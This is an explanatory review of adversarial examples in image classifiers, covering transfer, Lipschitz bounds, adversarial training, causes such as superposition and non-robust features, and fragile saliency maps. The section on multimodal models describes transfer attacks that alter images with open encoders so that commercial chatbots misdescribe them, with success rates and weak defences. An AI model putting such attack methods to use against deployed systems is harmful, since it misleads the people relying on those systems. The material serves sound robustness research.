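
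### Changes that also fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether networks that start from different random parameters have different weak points. They altered images to fool one network, then showed them to the others. Many of the images fooled those networks too, an effect now known as transfer.

The network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of the images altered for the network with 200, which in turn misclassified 6.6% of the images altered for the 100-unit network. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered images or on images with noise of standard deviation 0.1, so these errors must come from the particular changes. The 100-unit network misclassified even more of the images altered for the linear model with strong weight decay, 48.1%, but their distortion was also more than twice as large.

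Some of the other figures could be mistaken for evidence of transfer. When Szegedy and colleagues gave the same linear model images altered for the 100-unit network, it got 21.1% wrong. It had already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so the changes did not raise its error rate.

These models had all learned from the same images, which might have given them the same weaknesses, so Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same layout, and B had more units. This time they altered images from the separate test set and also enlarged each change to a distortion of 0.1.

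| Test images | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered for A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered for B (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered for C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
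| Altered for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes made for network A caused network C to make fewer than four additional errors per hundred images. Szegedy and colleagues write that a "relatively large fraction" of examples carries over to networks trained on different data, which is a generous description of a 5.9% rate. The amplified changes are much stronger evidence, since they produced a 43% error rate in network C, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

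Amplification probably helps because the search stops as soon as the image crosses A's boundary between two labels. C's boundary may lie a little further in the same direction, so crossing it takes a larger change. Two networks with no training images in common therefore share many weaknesses, which means the failures are not just accidents of one training run, at least for small networks on MNIST.

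### How much each layer can magnify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a way to measure a network's instability from its parameters. A small change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers, so they asked how much each layer could magnify it. If φₖ(x) is the output of layer k for an input x, they wanted a number Lₖ such that, for every input x and every change r:

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

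A layer of ReLU units can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of the operator norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The bias doesn't affect this limit because it is the same for both inputs, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. The limit for a network with K layers is therefore the product:

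L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

In AlexNet, the limits for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11. Their product, ignoring the network's normalisation steps, is about 793,000.

Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. One reason is that the layers may never all stretch the same change. Suppose the first layer doubles one signal and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has an operator norm of 2, so the limit is 4. But the two layers together leave both signals unchanged, so the true magnification is 1.

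The limit also says nothing by itself about labels. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by 100 makes the limit 100 times larger, but it also makes every score 100 times larger, so the highest score stays the highest and no label changes. What matters is the limit compared with the margin, the lead of the top score over the next. For a network that answers yes or no according to the sign of one score, the label is certain to stay the same for every change shorter than:

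guaranteed distance = |score| / L

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of this field, gives a version of the guarantee for any number of labels, based on the margin. A small enough limit therefore proves that no adversarial examples exist within a certain distance. For AlexNet the guarantee is nearly useless, because even with a margin of 10 it would cover only changes with a total length of about 0.00001. The ostrich changes had a length of about 2.5, if the images were 224 by 224 pixels in colour. For changes between those two lengths, the limit can't show whether an image is safe.

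### A guess about rare but dense pockets

If nearly every image has a misclassified neighbour, why do networks do so well on test images? Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable, so they hardly ever turn up in a test set, yet dense, so there is one near almost every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Every stretch of the number line contains fractions, but a number picked at random will almost certainly not be one. They added that they did not deeply understand how often adversarial examples occur.

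The first half of the guess fits the noise experiments, in which random changes rarely caused errors. The second half can't be literally true of a network like AlexNet, because the limit on magnification guarantees at least a tiny safe zone around any image with a clear margin. The same limit means that the scores can be very steep but can't jump, although the abstract calls the networks "fairly discontinuous". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. When they moved an image progressively further in a suitable direction, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances.

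### What the paper claims about interpretability

The experiments on altered images measure which label a network gives, so they don't test the paper's claim that expressive networks learn uninterpretable solutions. Szegedy and colleagues did not apply any explanation method to the altered images or try to trace how the network came to label a particular photograph an ostrich.

Szegedy and colleagues draw one conclusion about explanation, that labelling units by the images that activate them most doesn't reveal how the network behaves on images very close to ordinary ones. This is a good reason to be careful with such labels, but the same caution applies to any description of a network or a simpler model that researchers have checked only on ordinary inputs. In the paper, Szegedy and colleagues also write that the blind spots are related to the training data in a "non-obvious way". This describes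 what they understood in 2013 and leaves open whether somebody could work out the relation later.

### Image classifiers since then

As a remedy, Szegedy and colleagues kept adding new adversarial examples to the training images while training a small network on MNIST. This reduced its error rate on ordinary digits to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone. They did not report testing whether the network had become harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this using a faster attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

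This method, adversarial training, is still the most widely studied defence. Researchers now usually test it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that can change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, such as 8/255, which is eight steps of brightness. They count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of such defences, with ordinary networks. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was right on 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. An attacker could still turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about 18 of every hundred images. The average robust network was right on only 53.44% of attacked images.

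Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The best ordinary network for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, but it may have a better design than the robust networks, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Bunzel found that papers on new defences rarely report this gap.

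On ImageNet, one of the best robust classifiers, Swin-L, correctly classifies 79.7% of unaltered images and 62.3% when AutoAttack can change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its full range. If every value changes by that much, the distortion is 0.016, more than twice the average that made AlexNet label every photograph tested an ostrich. The two tests aren't quite the same, since the older search could make larger changes to a few pixels. Still, this is progress, because the original attack never failed.

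An attack that fails doesn't prove that an image is safe, because a better attack might succeed. The limit on magnification can provide such a proof. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large limits during training, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks designed to keep the limit low. One approach uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, so every layer has a limit of 1, and so does the whole network.

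Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this idea to build networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, their largest network classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly. For 41.2% of all images, its answer was correct and mathematically guaranteed to stay the same after any change of total length up to 36/255, or 0.14. Another version, trained for changes of length up to 1, had 41.0% accuracy and a guarantee for 22.4% of images. These are the best results of their kind, but the guarantees cover only small changes. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 1 is a distortion of only 0.0026, well below the ostrich average. The changes of 4/255 in the tests of Swin-L can have a length of about 6.

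### Robust networks that still disagree with people

Adversarial training protects a network's label for an image against small changes to the image, but it doesn't ensure that the network categorizes images as people do when they are further from its training images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,008 pictures, made with an image generator, on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. One classifier might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

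The four classifiers, which included Swin-L, agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The two classifiers compared on each picture always gave different answers, so exactly one matched the person's choice and the average agreement had to be 50%. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with human-like categories would also have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

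They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to create the pictures. On average, these agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree noticeably more often with people, although 17 is a small number for detecting such a trend. Robust classifiers disagreed on these pictures, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs.

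### Models that take both images and text

Chatbots that accept pictures usually have an image encoder, a network that converts each picture into lists of numbers the language model can use. Many use CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Without a defence, CLIP is as fragile as the networks of 2013. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that its average accuracy on eight image datasets fell from 61.4% to 0.0% when an attacker with full access to the model could change each pixel value by 4/255. With the paper's proposed defence, a model was still 68.93% accurate on pet photographs under changes of that size.

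A weak encoder affects the whole system. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images and captions them, with several encoders. Attacks of 4/255 reduced the model's captioning score from 100.3 to 9.6 with one encoder, but only from 87.6 to 55.0 with another.

Companies keep the parameters of their commercial models secret, so attackers can't run the original search on them. But attackers can alter an image to fool open models, and the same image may also fool commercial ones. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested this with five open image encoders in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). They took pairs of unrelated images and altered the first image in each pair until the encoders represented it much like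 the second. Then they asked commercial models to describe the altered image. Another model compared this description with a description of the second image and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success.

In August 2026 the attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of 1,000 pairs across five recent models. The same attack on the same pairs gives an idea of how much newer versions have improved:

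| Company | Earlier model | Success rate | Later model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

Results for other attacks are equally mixed. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models were harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models, while *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a success rate of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Simple defences help only somewhat. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models, compressing the images as JPEG files lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective of six defences lowered it to 58.7%.

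*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows three commercial models describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. But success rates depend heavily on how much the picture may be changed and what counts as success. Jia and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 steps of brightness per value, far more than the average of 1.7 that produced the ostriches. A similarity of 0.5 is also a lenient standard. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required 0.9 for a similar attack, and its success rates were only 3.3% on GPT-5.2 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. However, an attack that falls short of 0.9 may still have made the model describe the original picture wrongly.

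## What causes adversarial examples and what that implies for explanation

Szegedy and colleagues could make a network label any photograph they tried as an ostrich, but they could only guess why this was possible. Researchers have since proposed several causes, which have different implications for explanation. If adversarial examples come from simple arithmetic, a person can explain them completely, but if they arise because networks rely on patterns that people can't see, an explanation in familiar terms leaves out part of the cause. The proposed causes can operate together, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against the others.

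### Many small changes that add up

The simplest account blames linearity, which is usually what makes a model easy to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues start from a single weighted sum with n inputs. If each input changes by a small amount r, the sum shifts by:

shift = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose no input may change by more than ε. The largest shift comes from raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each term is then ε times the size of the weight, so if m is the average size of the weights:

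largest shift = ε × m × n

With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.5 and changes of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. In a logistic regression, that raises a score of −2 (a probability of 12%) to 3 (95%). If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical shift is only about 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or 0.16. This would explain why random noise does so little harm.

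Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks of ReLUs and similar units respond to small changes in their input much as a weighted sum would. Their attack calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value once, then moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They applied it to a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner (2020) discusses this case in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

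The success of such a crude attack is good evidence for this account. If the slopes changed completely between the original image and the altered one, measuring them only at the original would be a poor guide to how to alter it. The attack also works on fully linear models. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, a linear classifier of handwritten digits was wrong 99.9% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues also found that their most accurate linear classifier was about as easy to fool as their networks.

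But linearity and a large number of inputs aren't enough to make a model fragile. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) describes images with 3,072 values that are either all white (+1) or all black (−1), apart from a little noise. A linear classifier can average the values and check the sign, and no change smaller than 0.9 per value will fool it. The formula still holds, but each weight is only 1/3,072, so changing every value by ε shifts the score by at most ε. A linear model is easy to fool if its score adds up many weighted inputs that mostly cancel out on ordinary images, because an attacker can shift them all in the same direction.

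This account is reassuring for explanation, because a person can calculate a change's effect exactly even when the change looks meaningless to them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and their attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack moved each pixel up or down by 0.25, depending on the sign of its weight, so anyone can add up the 784 contributions and get the exact shift in the model's score. Yet a picture of those signs, which is the most damaging change possible at that size, doesn't look related to 3s or 7s.

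Goodfellow and colleagues also argue that deep networks, unlike linear models, can at least represent functions that resist such attacks. A resistant network must give the same answer around each training image and different answers elsewhere, which no linear model can do. If they are right, the nonlinearity that makes networks harder to explain is also needed to make them robust.

### Patterns that predict the label but look like noise

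In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that the fragile patterns help a classifier predict the correct label. Training rewards the classifier only for being right, so it uses any pattern that correlates with the label, whether or not a person could see it.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

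average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust otherwise.

Suppose a photo archive happens to store every cat photograph with an even brightness value in the top left pixel and every dog photograph with an odd one. Let the feature f be +1 for even values and −1 for odd ones, and let the label be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The average of f times the label is then 1, the highest possible, so the feature is perfectly useful within the archive. But an attacker can lower the average to −1 by changing that pixel by one step of brightness in each photograph.

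To find out whether real images contain useful patterns of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a different label for it, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image very slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They added the altered image to the new training set with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
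4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new labels were random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog as a cat. The second version is the stricter test, because a network that learned from the visible shapes in it would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
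|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something true about ordinary cats and dogs from changes that people can barely see. This could also explain transfer, because if different networks learn the same useful patterns from the data, a change that reverses those patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule set and found that the kinds that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

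In a further experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features a robust network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, even though the training included no adversarial examples. This shows that a network's vulnerability depends partly on its training data, not just on the training method.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) asks whether the altered images also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a linear model that could use only features proven to be robust. On the random-label set it reached 23.5% accuracy, so some of the success there came from robust features. On the fixed-rule set, the stricter version of the experiment, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leaked robust features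 do not explain the success there.

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples don't have to contain useful patterns, using an attack designed to make one network mislabel an image while ten others still label it correctly. The altered images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Images from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with images from the new attack, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels.

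Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a standard attack. The new network gave 23.7% of test images the correct label and 40.4% the label that the fixed rule would assign, so it relied more on the visible shapes than on the hidden changes. When the attack limited the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Networks can learn from the hidden patterns in both cases, but how strongly they rely on them depends on details of the attack.

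In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on ordinary test images. Wallace concludes that the original result is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Those errors carry information. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a meadow as a frog, and a second model can learn from this that frogs and green go together.

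The original team answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They see Wallace's result as another case of their own hypothesis, because the second model can only do well if the first model's errors reflect features that are useful on ordinary images. They also say they never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are just bugs. They claim that fixing all the bugs would not be enough, because useful but fragile patterns would remain. The fixed-rule experiment supports this modest claim well.

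### Whether invisible patterns rule out explanation

Ilyas and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion about interpretability. They write that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They add that methods that make an explanation look more sensible may hide patterns the model uses. If a network recognises a frog partly by its outline and partly by a faint texture, an explanation that mentions only the outline leaves out part of the cause.

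The second point is sound, but the first doesn't follow from the experiments. They show that hidden patterns are enough to classify many images, but they don't measure what share of an ordinary network's decision depends on those patterns. If that share is a tenth, an explanation in terms of ears and tails could still be faithful enough for most purposes.

Non-robust features can also be easy to understand. A feature is non-robust if a small change to the input can reverse the pattern, and the archive's odd and even pixels show that even an extremely fragile pattern can take only one sentence to explain. Nobody can see whether a brightness value is 118 or 119, but anyone can read it from the file. Similarly, doctors explain illnesses by bacteria and blood sugar levels, which nobody can see with the naked eye. An explanation needs a description of the pattern that people can understand and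 check, and nobody has one yet for most non-robust features.

There is some reason to think such descriptions are possible. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are quirks of a dataset from those entangled with robust features. An entangled feature responds to a small pattern that looks meaningless by itself but is tied to something a person would recognise. The paper argues that many of these features may be easier to interpret than the noise-like changes suggest.

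### Features that interfere with each other

In the superposition account, adversarial examples come from interference inside the network between features whose directions overlap. Ordinary images activate only a few features, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once and make it large.

In a layer with 400 units, two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 1/√400, or 0.05. Suppose 2,000 other features overlap with the feature for "ostrich" by this amount, some positively and some negatively. If an ordinary photograph fully activates 20 of them, their effects on the "ostrich" reading partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.05 × √20, or 0.22. An attacker can instead change all 2,000 by 0.01 each, in whichever direction raises the reading. Together these changes add 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1, as much as if an ostrich were in the picture. This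 is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, with overlaps in place of weights.

Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that small models with more superposition were easier to fool, but they hesitated to say how far this explained real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. They trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such models use more superposition when each feature is rarer, so they trained 30 models with features present in 10% to 100% of inputs. Models that stored more features per unit were generally easier to fool. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs.

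They then reversed the experiment by training the models on adversarial examples, which reduced the number of features per unit. In one comparison, an ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one. But the robust models were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

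The evidence from a real network is weaker, because nobody can directly set or measure its superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But the activations of robust networks may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

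They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. Ordinary images activated about 126, and images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated about 351, as the account predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack raised the number only to 128, so some attacks may work differently, at least in that stage.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. Their small network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer numbers and then has to identify the class with the most evidence. They calculated the most damaging change from the directions of the classes and compared it with the change found by a standard attack. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction, the similarity was 0.97 with six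 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This close match is less surprising given that the network is linear and the attack follows its slopes, which those directions largely determine.

Two other results are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that nothing needed to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The network's answer changed only when a different class actually had the most evidence. Stevinson and colleagues also varied how strongly the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way. When the data had no correlations, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. This rose to 98% when strong correlations made the arrangements almost identical.

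The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and forced each image through a narrow layer before the final answer. With two units in that layer, the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten units, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. The overlap between classes therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network, though features may still overlap in its earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

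If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, they partly share a cause with unreadable neurons, and reducing superposition would help with both. Gorton and Lewis point out that adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret. But superposition also offers the most detailed explanations of particular attacks. Someone who knows the directions of the features can identify which ones an attack used and predict whether it will work on another network.

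The account could be tested further on a retrained InceptionV1. Cammarata reported that nearly all the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If that is because the network has little superposition, it should also be unusually robust to adversarial examples.

### How many images a network accepts as cats

A geometric account of adversarial examples starts from the set of all images a network would classify as a cat, including images no camera would ever take. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected such images by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network classified it as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent ways in which these images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, they found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared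 with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class, depending on the method.

If the images a network calls "cat" span nearly every dimension of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks and found that the ones that were harder to fool had lower-dimensional classes. Even in the most robust networks, the classes had far more dimensions than the set of photographs does.

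The size of the gap partly reflects the method. Each search starts from different random noise and stops as soon as the network reaches high confidence, so the final images keep much of that noise, and random noise varies in every dimension. The comparison between networks is more informative, because the search must remove more of the noise before a robust network reaches high confidence.

This account describes the problem more than it explains its cause, but it does show how a familiar word can mislead in an explanation. A network's category "cat" includes countless images that look like static to people. Someone who hears that the network "recognised a cat" will assume that its category is roughly the human one, and so will misjudge what would change its answer.

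### Whether the patterns are real

Even a pattern that predicts the labels of new images may not be a property of the things in those images. The philosopher Buckner argues that the debate about whether fragile patterns are signal or noise overlooks artefacts, which help with prediction but are partly produced by the instrument. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, even though there was no flare in the scene. Someone who understands cameras can use the flare without being misled.

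Buckner doesn't conclude that scientists should ignore such patterns. When DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, it beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks may do this by detecting patterns spread across the whole molecule, like the fragile patterns in images. The protein patterns could be real properties that humans are badly equipped to notice, just as some birds see colours in plumage that looks dull to people. They could also be artefacts, and good predictions alone can't show which they are.

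Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same patterns, and testing whether people can use a pattern to bring about a result. Transfer between networks is weak evidence that different methods find the same patterns, because those networks have a similar design and training. The distinction matters most when someone wants to act on an explanation. If a network diagnoses a disease from an artefact of the scanner, a faithful explanation of its answer gives no information about the patient's body.

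Testing a pattern on people can show whether it is peculiar to networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one altered to make networks see a cat and the other to make them see something else. People could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like version. When no pixel value had changed by more than two steps of brightness, people chose the same version as networks would in 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that had played no part in making the images chose that version in 85.3% of trials.

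The effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. People gave different answers about the same pair depending on which class the researchers asked about, so they weren't just picking the more distorted image. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

Earlier studies with more visible changes had less consistent results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine gave to an altered image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, and attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour.

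The 2023 result makes it less likely that the patterns are purely artefacts of networks. It is also slight evidence that a pattern can be invisible to people and still mean something to them. The participants' choices depended partly on changes they would probably have dismissed as noise, so their explanations of those choices would also have left out part of the cause.

### From adversarial examples to opacity

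A model can have adversarial examples and still be transparent, so they don't prove that networks are opaque, though people often cite them as proof. The archive's pixel rule, "even means cat, odd means dog," is as transparent as a model can be. It is right on every photograph in the archive, yet an invisible change reverses its answer on every one of them. The logistic regression for 3s and 7s is a more realistic case. Its 784 weights are too many to hold in mind, but that difficulty comes from its size, not from its adversarial examples.

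A network can also be opaque without having adversarial examples. A few of the robust networks described earlier are guaranteed, for some images, to give the same answer after any sufficiently small change, but the guarantee doesn't explain why the network called an image a lion. If engineers could extend it to every image and every change too small to see, they would solve the problem of adversarial examples without explaining any of the network's answers.

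A weaker version of the argument treats adversarial examples as evidence, but not proof, that a network is hard to explain. How good this evidence is depends on why the network is fragile, so we can't infer much from fragility without knowing its cause. If a model is fragile because of superposition, its units probably respond to several unrelated things, which does make it harder to interpret. If it is fragile because many small weights add up, the fragility is not evidence of opacity, since a linear model has the same weakness.

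Adversarial examples show that a plausible account of how a network handles typical cases can fail on cases very close to them. Suppose someone explains that GoogLeNet recognises pandas by their black eye patches and white faces. This account may fit thousands of photographs, but it wrongly implies that the network will still classify the altered image as a panda, since the eye patches and face are the same. Testing the account on additional ordinary photographs would not have revealed the error, because random variation almost never produces the changes that an attacker looks for.

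The account may still be right about the original photograph despite this failure. If Ilyas and colleagues' explanation applies, the account was at least incomplete, because the network was already using faint patterns in the unaltered image and the attack reversed them. If the altered panda is instead a bug of the kind Nakkiran constructed, those patterns may have played no part in the original answer, and the eye patches could be the reason for it. The altered image looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to remove the faint patterns from the original photograph, leave the panda's face as it was, and see whether the network still recognised the panda.

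## How small input changes upset the explanations themselves

A tiny change to a photograph can make an explanation wrong by changing the network's answer, as with the altered panda. It can also change the explanation while the answer stays the same. Suppose a network gives the same label to two photographs that a person can't tell apart, but a saliency map highlights the panda's face in one and the bamboo behind it in the other. The problem could be the map, the network, or what people expect a map to show.

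### How attribution methods assign scores

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. Software calculates how steeply the score for the network's chosen label changes with each pixel's value, and draws the pixels with the steepest slopes brightest. This takes only one backward pass through the network. But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes, so the map can miss an important feature if the score has already levelled off.

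Integrated gradients address this by averaging slopes along a straight line from a baseline b, often a black image, to the actual input x:

score for input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope in xᵢ between b and x

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at b, a property called completeness. In the exclusive-or network, both inputs score zero at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), because the slopes cancel as they did in the plain average. Completeness still holds, since the output is 0 at both points.

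LIME hides random patches of an image and records how the output changes, rather than using slopes. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. In principle, it starts from a baseline and adds the features one at a time, in every possible order. Each feature's score is the average change in the output when it is added. A loan application with 20 features has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so software usually has to approximate. At (1, 1) in the exclusive-or network, adding either input first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so SHAP also gives both inputs a score of zero.

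### Same label, different map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences in activation back from the output. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, labelled correctly. For each photograph, they searched for a change that would alter the explanation map as much as possible while keeping the label, and they limited the change to eight steps of brightness per pixel value.

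They compared the maps before and after using two measures. The first, rank correlation, measures how closely the pixels keep their order of importance. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The second is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top 1,000.

Even random changes of eight steps reduced this share to less than 30% on average for all three methods, and the changes found by deliberate search had a far larger effect on both measures. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients were the hardest to upset. In one example, the focus of the map for a correctly labelled truck shifted to a cloud above the truck.

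The figure for random changes overstates the disruption. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224 image would share only about 2% of their top pixels by chance, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Importance moved between neighbouring pixels, which matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the network used the truck. The deliberate changes are more serious because they move the whole focus of the map.

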